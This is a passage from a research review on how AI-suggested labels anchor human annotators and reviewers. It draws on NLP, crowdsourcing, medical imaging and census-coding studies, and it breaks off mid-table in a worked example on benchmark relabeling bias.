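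The classifier still seems to have influenced the students' labels on the remaining tweets, which had no expert labels. The group without suggestions labeled 40.1% of these tweets unrelated and 34.6% comments, while the group with suggestions labeled 32.7% unrelated and 41.5% comments. This shift matches the classifier's most common error, which was to mistake unrelated tweets for comments. But it may also have been an improvement, since the experts labeled only 26.5% of their own random sample unrelated and 44.5% comments. With seven students in each group, some of the difference may be due to chance.

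### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the studies measured different things. Berzak and colleagues tested whether the finished labels favoured the program that suggested them, while most of the others tested whether the labels were accurate. Labels can be just as accurate and still strongly favour the program.

Suppose a model labels 100 items and gets 90 right. A person who labels the same items without seeing those labels makes five mistakes, all on items the model got right. The person's answer key is 95% correct, and the model scores 85 against it, losing ten points for its own errors and five for the person's. If the person instead corrects the model's labels and fixes only five of its ten errors, the key is again 95% correct, but the model scores 95. Checking the accuracy of the two keys would not reveal this difference. Mikulová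 and colleagues' result fits either case, as does the stronger annotator's steady 98% in Fort and Sagot's experiment.

Agreement between annotators can't show whether suggested labels anchored them, since both may be copying the same suggestions, but researchers still use it as a test. In *Digital Registrar*, a 2026 study, two pathologists corrected a language model's drafts. To check for anchoring, they also relabeled 196 cases without the drafts, and their agreement with each other barely changed.

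In studies that measured accuracy, the source of the reference labels matters. In several of the favourable studies, those labels were closely related to the suggested ones.

| Study | Accuracy without suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions | Source of the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues | 94.6% | 96.0% | Brown Corpus, which also trained the tagger, after hand correction |
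| Fort and Sagot, best tagger | 98.4% and 94.1% | 98.2% and 97.1% | Penn Treebank, which also trained the tagger |
| Mikulová and colleagues, no other aids | 94.5% | 95.0% | The annotators' own versions, half of them from parser drafts |
| *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, fixed classifier | 71% | 91% | Expert labels that also trained the classifier |

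A person who adopts a tagger's conventions will match reference labels that follow the same conventions, whether or not those conventions are better. Fort and Sagot noticed this problem and judged their stronger annotator's unaided tags better than the Penn Treebank's, so any departure from the treebank that counted as an error may have been a correction. Berzak and colleagues avoided the problem by having people choose between the labels blind, and theirs is the experiment in which pre-annotation lowered quality. It is only one experiment with five students, but this way of judging quality seems fairer.

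Some errors were also easier to notice than others. One tweet joked that "extraordinary measures" had led a Hamburg bar, the Elbschlosskeller, to get a working door lock, and the German classifier labeled it a comment on government policy. Anyone who reads the tweet can see the mistake. A participle tagged as an adjective is much easier to let pass, because the wrong label is nearly right. Annotators can also miss items that the software left unmarked. Fort and Sagot describe an earlier experiment in which annotators marking up names in text overlooked names that the software had not marked. This can't happen when every word gets a tag, but it can in the clinical tasks, where the annotator has to find the terms as well as label them.

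Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff's *Pre-annotation Matters* compared three ways of pre-annotating an Alsatian dialect and found that annotators adapted their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. If reviewers adapt this way, a better model will leave fewer errors, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

Training seems to reduce anchoring but doesn't remove it. Fort and Sagot cite an experiment on Hindi and Bangla in which suggested tags influenced untrained annotators more than trained ones. Berzak and colleagues expected their students' long experience to weaken anchoring. After seven months of training and practice, the students still approved labels that only one parser had suggested, and their fellow students then judged most of those labels to be worse than a person's.

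## How far do today's models move people's labels?

Researchers had to train a tagger or parser for one task, usually one with a detailed rulebook. A language model can suggest labels for almost any task from a written description, including tasks where the rules are loose and reasonable people disagree. Much of the research on language models' suggestions covers such tasks, and some of it found far larger shifts than the five or six points seen among the CIFAR-10 annotators and the bail judges.

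### Crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's labels

Schroeder and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Their main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccination and community resources. Community workers had drawn up 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines and wanting to get back to normal. Crowdworkers read a quote of about 600 characters and selected every theme that applied. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme became a reference label if at least three of them chose it.

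One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked for the quote, shown, depending on the group, as a line of "suggested tags" under the text, as the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or as highlighted options in the answer form. A fifth group saw tags from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The last two groups used a longer list of 41 themes to label 200 quotes from conversations held in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election, one with GPT-4's tags and one without. Nobody worked in more than one group.

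The preprint reports 410 annotators and the published version reports 350. The smaller number fits the design better. Seven groups each labeled 200 quotes five times, which makes 7,000 annotations, or 350 people at 20 quotes each. The larger number may include people whose unfinished tasks went to somebody else.

The suggestions saved no time. Workers without them spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York quote, those with highlighted suggestions spent 66, and those who read GPT-4's tags as text spent 78 or 79. But the aided workers also had to rate how helpful the tags were, so the labeling itself may not have been slower. In New York, every aided group reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task than the unaided group. Workers failed simple comprehension questions at about the same rate with or without suggestions.

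When workers saw no suggestions, the majority applied 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw its tags, depending on the display. Llama's tags had a weaker but still strong effect, and the majority adopted 65% of them. Workers found the tags about equally helpful whether or not they knew an AI had produced them.

Majority voting makes this shift look larger than the change in each person's judgement, because it amplifies a lean that all the voters share, even though it protects a dataset against scattered mistakes. If each worker has a 40% chance of choosing a theme unaided and a 60% chance after seeing it suggested, the chance that at least three out of five choose it rises from 32% to 68%.

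### What happened to GPT-4's score

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 twice on the New York quotes, first against the unaided workers' labels and then against those of workers who had read its tags as text. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also reference labels) with recall (the share of the reference labels that the model found):

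F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Theme | GPT-4's F1 against unaided workers | GPT-4's F1 against workers who saw its tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 20 themes | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Community organizations: health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Community organizations: trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Vaccine hesitancy: mistrust or skepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
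| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 had labeled each quote once, so its answers were the same in both columns and only the reference labels had changed. Llama's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 for the same reason. The language models gained more than 30 points out of 100 from this effect, compared with six or seven for the parsers in the experiment by Berzak and colleagues. GPT-4's score didn't change on the theme where it already matched the unaided workers well, presumably because its suggestions could change few labels there.

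Anchoring on one model's labels can also raise other models' scores. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama scored 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's. If reviewers copied GPT-4 outright, Llama's score would rise by 18 points even though no reviewer had seen Llama's suggestions. A comparison between two models can therefore look stable while both scores are inflated.

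Some of the added labels may have been right. People working through a long list of themes overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels what a text reveals about its writer, describes cases that human annotators missed and a language model caught. In one, the Italian remark "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") was a sign that the writer is vegetarian. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have interpreted a theme such as "health education and support" differently from the workers, who then adopted its reading. The experiment had no independent reference labels, so we can't tell how much of the change was improvement. In either case, 0.79 isn't a fair measure of GPT-4, because GPT-4 had helped to produce the labels it was graded against.

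Anchoring could also mislead a researcher studying the New Yorkers rather than the model. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated, with 4 quotes. In the labels made with GPT-4's tags shown as text, it had 19, tied for second most common. A health department using the second set would conclude that data persuades people, but that result might come from GPT-4.

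### Do experts hold out better?

Schroeder and colleagues left open whether experts would resist a model's suggested labels more than crowdworkers, who are paid by the task and have no stake in the subject. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts analyze hour-long interviews with people shaping AI policy in India.

In the first stage, the four experts drew up lists of topics. Two had GPT-4's list of 22 topics and its labels on the transcripts, and the other two had only the transcripts. The unaided pair found 14 and 21 topics and merged them into a list of 27. The aided pair mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and ended with 12. With only two people on each side, personal habits may explain some of this gap.

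All four experts then discussed both lists and settled on 20 topics. Five of these had no counterpart in GPT-4's list, though the unaided pair had considered them important. One was "policing and surveillance", which covered a small part of the interviews but which the experts defended firmly. The five topics might never have come up if everyone had started from GPT-4's list.

In the second stage, each expert labeled two new interviews, paragraph by paragraph, one with GPT-4's labels showing and one without. Each interview had one aided and one unaided reader. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without the labels and 0.72 with them, and kappa was higher with them on all four interviews. One expert, who was interrupted throughout, had the lowest kappa of any expert without the labels (0.29) and the highest with them (0.84). Without this expert, the difference is still large,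 with averages of 0.49 and 0.67.

Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about one in a hundred trillion for the difference. This overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats 176 paragraphs from only four people as independent evidence. The difference went in the same direction in all four interviews, which is more persuasive.

The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, worked much faster with suggestions. Their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute, again excluding the expert who was interrupted. That is roughly the speed at which adults read English prose silently, which leaves little time to consider twenty possible topics for each paragraph. All four experts said they would like to use such suggestions in their work. As with the crowdworkers, there were no independent correct labels to compare against, so it is unknown whether the faster labels were worse.

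Medical experiments can say more about size because they often ask for a number. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Earlier research found that people generally move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help moved about 54%. Neither figure is a sign of error, since moving halfway is reasonable when the adviser is independent and about as good as the person taking the advice.

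In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, wrong AI advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies in other medical fields. The team also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong output from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. Experts seem to be less easily led than crowdworkers, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is loose.

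### When annotators start to agree

The experiments so far compare either different people or different documents. In *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators work on English social media comments about the housing market in two rounds. The annotators recorded how worried each writer was, what the writer thought affected affordability, and what the writer thought made matters better or worse. They labeled one set of comments themselves in the first round, then curated a language model's labels on another set in the second.

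In the second round, the annotators agreed with one another much more, used the labels in significantly different proportions and combined them differently. Practice could explain some of the extra agreement, since they had already labeled a whole dataset. Differences in the second set's comments could also have contributed, but this is less likely because the model's own labels showed no similar shift. Francis and colleagues conclude that curating a model's labels erodes the annotators' own perspectives. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though a blind group labeling the second set would have settled the question.

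A study of video labeling found a milder result. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to divide 30 videos into segments and mark each as normal or abnormal, with "abnormal" meaning a crime, an accident or a catastrophe. It is often unclear when such events begin and end. For each video, three volunteers labeled from scratch, and three others saw segments proposed by a model that groups similar frames. They could copy these segments into their own workspace and adjust them.

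The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 seconds to 146. They also raised agreement slightly, from 0.62 among unaided volunteers to 0.67 among aided ones, as measured by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for identical segmentations. The change may have been small because volunteers had to copy a proposed segment before it counted, whereas the highlighted themes in the New York experiment were already on the answer form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the interface, the task and who is accountable.

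Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that the suggestions did not distort anyone's judgement, because aided and unaided volunteers matched the consensus equally well (0.64 and 0.63). But the consensus came from all six volunteers on each video, including the three who had seen the suggestions. If those three accept the same wrong boundary, it needs only one more vote for a majority. Comparing aided volunteers with the consensus of the unaided ones would have been a fairer test.

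Another of their measurements suggests that the model did influence volunteers somewhat. They scored how similar the frames within a segment were, compared with frames elsewhere, and aided volunteers' segments scored higher in 25 of the 30 videos. They computed this score with the same family of image model that had proposed the segments. Volunteers could therefore have scored higher by keeping the model's boundaries, but they could also have done so by working more carefully.

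### Two cases where little changed

Some teams found that removing the suggestions had little effect on people's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels on 40 Polish texts. Each text had 24 yes-or-no labels, such as whether it was sad, ironic or trustworthy. The annotators agreed with each other, and with the model, between 70% and 80% of the time. When they labeled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the answers.

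This check is better than most because it measures agreement with the model as well as between annotators. But it is very small, and the blind round came after the annotators had worked with the model's labels and perhaps learned to label as it does. The result is still plausible, because a suggestion can change a person's label only where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, and these annotators disagreed with the model much less than the New York crowdworkers did.

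The other, much larger case is *Digital Registrar*, a system that turns pathologists' free-text cancer reports into structured records. To create reference labels for 893 reports, two pathologists edited a language model's draft of each record, and a third, more senior one settled their differences. Kappa between the two was 0.84 over 41 fields, such as tumor grade. When both also labeled 196 of the reports without the draft, the mean difference in kappa was 0.015 and the median was zero. Of 93 comparisons, 72 showed no change. The paper concludes that the draft doesn't systematically anchor annotators.

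But the pathologists could also have agreed on the draft's mistakes. If a report describes a grade 2 tumor and the draft lists grade 3, both pathologists may write 2 when working alone and both may leave the 3 unchanged when working from the draft. Kappa is the same in both cases, but the second label is wrong, and a model that also outputs 3 is scored as correct.

Kappa can rise when people copy, as it did for the invented annotators who copied a model's label on half their items, but it has little room to rise when they already agree. On the assumptions of that example, if each annotator copies the model on a share *c* of the items, then

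rise in kappa = c² × (1 − κ)

where κ is the kappa between them when they work alone. For the pathologists κ was about 0.83, so a rise of 0.015 gives c² = 0.015 / 0.17 ≈ 0.09 and c ≈ 0.3. In other words, two pathologists who each copied the draft on three records in ten would have produced about the difference that the paper reports as negligible. They would also have adopted at least three in ten of the draft's errors. Real pathologists surely don't copy at random like this, and they may have copied much less.

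The paper breaks its 93 comparisons down by annotator as well as by organ and field, so the kappas may compare each pathologist with the reference labels instead of with the other pathologist. If so, they would be stronger evidence against anchoring. The reference labels came from the version made with the draft, so if the draft had introduced many errors, a pathologist working without it should have matched those labels noticeably less often. The main worry would then be that the pathologists remembered cases they had already labeled.

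The team could test for anchoring directly without new labeling, because it has the drafts and both sets of labels for the 196 reports. It could count how often each pathologist's labels matched the draft when the pathologist had seen it and when they hadn't, and look separately at the values where the draft was wrong. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much anchoring affects the 92.0% accuracy that the paper reports for its extraction model, because the reference labels began as a language model's draft.

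### Explanations beside the label

People who check a label often see other information alongside it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this twice, at least 28 days apart, once alone and once with a small image classifier. In the aided session, the student gave a first diagnosis and then saw the classifier's answer, its confidence and a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it. By design, the classifier's answers matched the public dataset's labels on only 35 of the 50 images, so that students would have mistakes to catch.

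With the classifier's help, the students' scores against the public labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3%. But the team had trained the classifier on labels from the same public source, so they asked one radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images independently, without seeing any earlier labels. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images too doubtful to call. On the 27 clear ones, the students' scores against the panel's labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

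So most of the apparent improvement came from the doubtful images. Most likely, the classifier had learned how the public dataset happened to sort doubtful knees, and the students picked this up from it. This would raise their accuracy when they were graded against the public labels. The panel's labels are also an imperfect standard, because its members agreed poorly before they discussed the images (kappa was 0.18 on the full five-grade scale). And 27 images are too few to detect a modest real gain. Calling every clear image diseased would have scored 77.8%.

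Every student in the aided session saw the heatmap, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation. A heatmap also explains much less than the complete derivation from a reasoning model that benchmark reviewers often see in 2026. The closest test of such explanations is the RITE check by Zhang and colleagues, in which volunteers read an automatic judge's reasons, but it had only six volunteers and no group that saw the verdict alone. A full derivation might persuade reviewers more strongly than a bare label, but it might also expose a faulty step that the label would hide. Measuring the difference would require showing experts the same answers, some of them wrong, with and without the derivation, which none of the experiments described here did.

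### Questions of judgement and questions with one answer

The harm a suggested label does depends on whether the item has a single right answer. If three of five readers hear mistrust of vaccines in a quote and two don't, the split may reflect real ambiguity in the quote, and some researchers build datasets to record such splits. A suggested label that brings all five readers to "yes" removes two legitimate readings, even though nobody has necessarily made a mistake. Researchers can detect this loss without deciding who is right by comparing how often people use each label, and how much they disagree, with the results from a blind group that saw no suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues point out that higher agreement is an improvement here only if the model's reading is more correct than the people's, which is hard to establish on a subjective task.

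An emissions figure copied from a company's table, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, either matches the table or doesn't. In such a task, disagreement between annotators is useful only as a warning that someone should check the figure again. When everyone accepts a wrong suggestion, it adds an error to the dataset and removes that warning. The undercorrection rate is the right measure for such tasks, and an expert can settle each case by checking the table.

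Some benchmark items are open to interpretation, like the quote, even though they usually come with one reference label, as if they were as clear-cut as the emissions figure. The public dataset gave a firm grade to all 23 knees that the panel found doubtful, and the physics question about the mass on a spring had two defensible answers but one reference label. If a reviewer adopts a model's interpretation of such a question, that interpretation becomes the reference label, and other models lose points for answers based on the alternative.

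## Why do reviewers accept wrong labels, and which reviewers do so most?

Statistical offices dealt with this problem decades before language models. People describe their occupation or industry on a census form in their own words, and clerks called coders assign each answer a number from a standard list. Coders make many mistakes, so offices had a second clerk check their work. The cheap way was to show the second clerk the first one's code. Statisticians call this dependent verification, because the checker's decision depends partly on the earlier one. A reviewer who checks a model's suggested label does much the same job.

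Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes a test of how well checking worked in Sweden's 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently coded a sample of forms that clerks had already coded and checked, and any code that at least two of the three chose counted as correct. In one part of the sample, checking had reduced the original coders' errors from 19 to 9 in 1,147 cases (by 53%) on an easy variable, each person's relationship to the head of the household. On industry, a harder variable with a three-digit code, it had reduced errors from 80 to 53 in 548 cases (by 34%).

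Lyberg notes that this probably makes the checkers look worse than they were, because some "wrong" codes matched the choice of one of the three skilled coders. Even so, Statistics Sweden often assumed that checkers miss half the errors. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that checkers in their own experiments missed at least half the errors. They found a similar but milder problem among fieldworkers correcting lists of the housing units in an area, who added only 81% of the missing units.

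Checkers missed some errors because coding is hard. The three skilled coders were unanimous on only 86% of the industry cases, so a checker working blind would also have got some of them wrong. There is better evidence from the United States that the first code swayed the checkers. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* reports that at the National Center for Health Statistics and the Census Bureau, dependent checkers accepted up to 70% of wrong codes in some cases but almost never changed a right one. Checkers who were merely bad at coding would have changed right codes to wrong ones more often.

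Such checkers can make a quality control system almost useless. Harris considers a scheme in which a checker examines 90 records from a batch and passes the batch if they find no more than seven errors. A batch with 14% of its codes wrong has about a 5% chance of passing if the checker catches every error, and about 71% if they miss half. A team that spot-checks a relabeled benchmark by showing people the new labels could be misled in the same way.

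### Four reasons to let a wrong code stand

Lyberg and colleagues explained the missed errors with four principles from social psychology, which Beck and colleagues later applied to AI suggestions.

- People try to save effort. Accepting a label takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding the right one.
- They rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, such as judging a source by its first few answers instead of assessing each answer.
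- Their feelings about a source can outweigh their reasoning. They may accept an answer because the source seems familiar or competent.
- They expect a system to be logical, so they assume that there is a reason behind an odd answer even when it is just a mistake.

The last principle may matter a lot when the source is a strong model. A reviewer who can't follow one step of a long derivation may reasonably suspect that the step is correct for a reason they don't see. But Beck and colleagues couldn't observe what people expected of the system, so they tested only the first three principles and whether a cash bonus would make people more careful.

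### A test with planted errors

In their experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States each checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker marked correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the suggestions, and they randomly and independently varied three things, which made eight groups.

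| What varied | The two versions | Effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a figure | Enter the right value, or just mark the figure incorrect | Fewer corrections, more undercorrection, less overcorrection |
| First three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Pay | A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, or no bonus | No clear effect |

Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where every group saw the same four wrong and three right suggestions. Workers who had to enter a replacement value were right 68% of the time, and those who didn't were right 66%. This difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared in a regression that controlled for factors such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent. Both groups did only modestly better than the 57% a worker would have scored by marking all seven suggestions incorrect.

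Extra work led people to accept more wrong figures without lowering their accuracy, probably because they became less willing to reject anything and so made fewer false corrections as well as fewer true ones. Whether that helps or harms a dataset depends on how many of the suggestions are wrong. For relabeling, it matters which verdict takes more work. Requiring a written justification only from reviewers who overrule the model would presumably push them towards the model, and requiring it only from those who overrule the reference label would push them towards that label.

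The bonus may have failed because it was small and went to only one worker in ten, or because workers were already doing their best on a hard task. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with right ones, so the errors don't seem to have slowed them down.

Workers' attitudes towards AI were the strongest predictor of their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six survey questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more of the wrong figures. The sceptics made more corrections and were more accurate overall, although some of their corrections replaced right figures. The pattern held after Beck and colleagues controlled for demographics and time.

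Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so scepticism about AI could reflect something else, such as a generally careful temperament. The sceptics' higher accuracy may also be partly due to the design, because four out of seven suggestions were wrong, which favours people inclined to reject them. That advantage would shrink or disappear if nine out of ten suggestions were right. But the finding that AI enthusiasts let more errors through doesn't depend on the proportion of wrong suggestions.

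Workers who had not taken the survey performed like those who favoured AI. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers, who tend to view AI positively, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems themselves. This is a concern for benchmarks because AI researchers often organize the corrections and sometimes also review the items.

### Errors that look right

The workers' success also depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelt values, such as a figure with two digits confused, and about 77% of values from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for another year or another type of emissions. But when spotting the error required understanding the labeling rules, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen.

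They did even worse on a table from BlackBerry, where only 21% of workers accepted the suggested figure, which was right. Recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. On the hard tables, workers accepted a wrong figure 69% of the time, and simple deference to the AI can't explain why they accepted the right one so much less often. They probably went by what looked right to them, which was misleading on these tables.

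The 31% figure seems to come from a single table, so its exact value matters less than the size of the gap. A reviewer can check a misspelt number just by comparing two strings of digits, but needs nearly as much understanding to check an answer that breaks a rule as to produce the right one.

Most errors on expert-level benchmark items are probably of the harder kind. A strong model rarely miscopies a number. When it gets a physics problem wrong, it is more likely to have used an approximation that doesn't hold in that case or read the question in a way its author didn't intend, and the rest of its derivation can be flawless. In the census figures, checkers likewise caught a smaller share of errors in industry codes than in household relationships. Harris also considered dependent checking suitable for details such as age and sex but not for medical coding, which takes extensive training.

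In the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) observes that a doctor can easily check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review from 2026, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

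Catching most obvious errors is weak evidence that a reviewer checks labels carefully. An expert who notices every swapped digit in a batch of chemistry questions may still approve most of the answers that rest on a bad assumption.

### Does expertise protect?

Lyberg argued that the share of errors a checker catches is fairly stable. Suppose weaker coders get 20% of codes wrong, better coders get 10% wrong, and every checker catches half of the errors. If the better coders check the weaker ones, 10% of the final codes are wrong, but if the weaker coders check the better ones, only 5% are. Lyberg therefore proposed putting the best people on the first round of coding, but managers resisted.

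Later experiments in medicine, where researchers can compare readers with different amounts of experience, suggest that checkers' skill matters more than this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

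| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine. When the suggestions were wrong, they did more than twice as well as the beginners but still rated fewer than half of the images correctly. When the suggestions were right, experience made hardly any difference, so a test with only right suggestions would have missed this gap.

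These figures don't measure anchoring effects, because they include no ratings made without a suggestion. The radiologists chose the wrong category for about one image in five even when the suggestion was right, so they would surely have made some mistakes without help. Wrong suggestions also influenced less experienced readers more. When the supposed AI suggested too high a category, the average bias towards it, on the study's own measure, was 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced.

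Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were simulated, that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The high error rate is a good reason not to apply the numbers to hospitals, but it is less of a problem for relabeling, where the model can easily be wrong on 30% or more of the flagged items.

Other experiments found that wrong suggestions did not sway specialists. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with an AI's findings marked and once without. On the scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately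 experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers' shift is large, but with only three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that expertise gives full protection.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, found a similar divide. On malignant cases, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents, while residents who had completed a dedicated breast imaging rotation did about as well as when the output was right. The early-stage residents also struggled when the output was right, choosing the correct BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases.

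The tasks may explain why very experienced radiologists still went wrong on the mammograms. Someone who has seen many brain scans can recognize a harmless variation in a blood vessel, but adjacent BI-RADS categories have no sharp boundary, so a suggestion can decide a close call. If this is right, skill at the specific judgement protects reviewers, and seniority or a general qualification helps only as far as it brings that skill. A doctoral student in physics who reviews a question from another subfield may then be more like an inexperienced radiologist than a veteran.

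Knowing about AI doesn't seem to reliably protect reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases, and the others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though consulting the model was optional. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without being enough.

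People also defer to wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. This fits the census findings, where clerks deferred to another clerk. It also suggests that a wrong reference label attributed to a respected specialist could sway a reviewer as easily as one from a model.

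### Confidence, track record and time

People also adjust their trust to the system they are working with, though not always helpfully. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) had 54 crowdworkers sort customers' messages to a phone company into 21 categories. Nineteen had no help. The others saw a model's five most likely labels, with bars showing its confidence in each, and could open the full list of categories. One group had a weak model, whose top label was right for 44% of the messages, and the other had a stronger model, whose top label was right for 59%.

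Unaided workers were 72% accurate, compared with 79% for those with the weak model and 78% for those with the strong model. These overall figures support Desmond and colleagues' conclusion that workers did not rely on the models too much. But when the weak model was wrong, workers agreed with it only 11% of the time, compared with 26% for the strong model. Multiplying these rates by each model's error rate shows that workers agreed with the weak model's errors on about 6% of all messages and the strong model's on about 11%, even though the strong model made fewer errors.

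Desmond and colleagues suspect that confidence was the reason. The weak model was often very confident and plainly wrong, which may have made workers wary, while the strong model gave less confident scores and was right more often. But the messages the strong model got wrong were probably also harder, and people may have made some of the same mistakes without its suggestions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both apply to benchmark review with a strong model.

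Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on systems that had outperformed others, and in which seeing a system's strengths before its weaknesses led to more reliance and more errors. They also cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it, even though it did better than humans. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, reports a senior radiologist's warning that many colleagues might distrust a new system because they had had bad experiences with older detection software.

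It is therefore a little surprising that the first three suggestions made no difference in the emissions experiment. One explanation is that early errors make people wary only if they notice them, and many workers probably missed some. Reviewers of benchmark items are in a similar position, because they may never learn whether the model was right on the hardest items. They do know its reputation, and perhaps that it was right on the last dozen items.

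Beck and colleagues cite another experiment which found that time pressure makes anchoring worse. Evidence from their own workers is mixed. Time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, but in the regression slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. If a problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the reviewer has twenty minutes, the reviewer can do little more than read the model's solution and look for a flaw.

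Showing reviewers an explanation beside the label may not stop them from accepting wrong labels. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez argues that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, but rates the evidence for this as preliminary. Beck and colleagues note, citing earlier work on misleading explanations, that a bad explanation can do harm even when the label is right.

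Doctors don't always accept a fluent answer. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have prompted it badly, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions because they contradicted their first impression. The trial didn't test either explanation.

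## What happens when reviewers check only the items a model disputes?

In most experiments on suggested labels, researchers chose which items people saw, but when a team relabels a benchmark, the selection usually depends on the model because only flagged items go to review. This creates a bias even if the model's labels don't influence the reviewers. If a reference label is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, nobody reviews the item and the model's answer is still scored as correct.

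Anchoring affects the items people do review. When a reviewer accepts the model's wrong answer, the model gains a point it had rightly lost. This adds to the bias from checking only disputed items, which also raises the model's score.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions, and 100 of its reference labels are wrong. A model answers 85% of the questions correctly, both where the label is right and where it is wrong. When it errs, it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. The items fall into five groups.

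| Reference label | Model's answer | Items | Model gets the point? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 765 | Yes | No |
| Right | Wrong | 135 | No | Yes |
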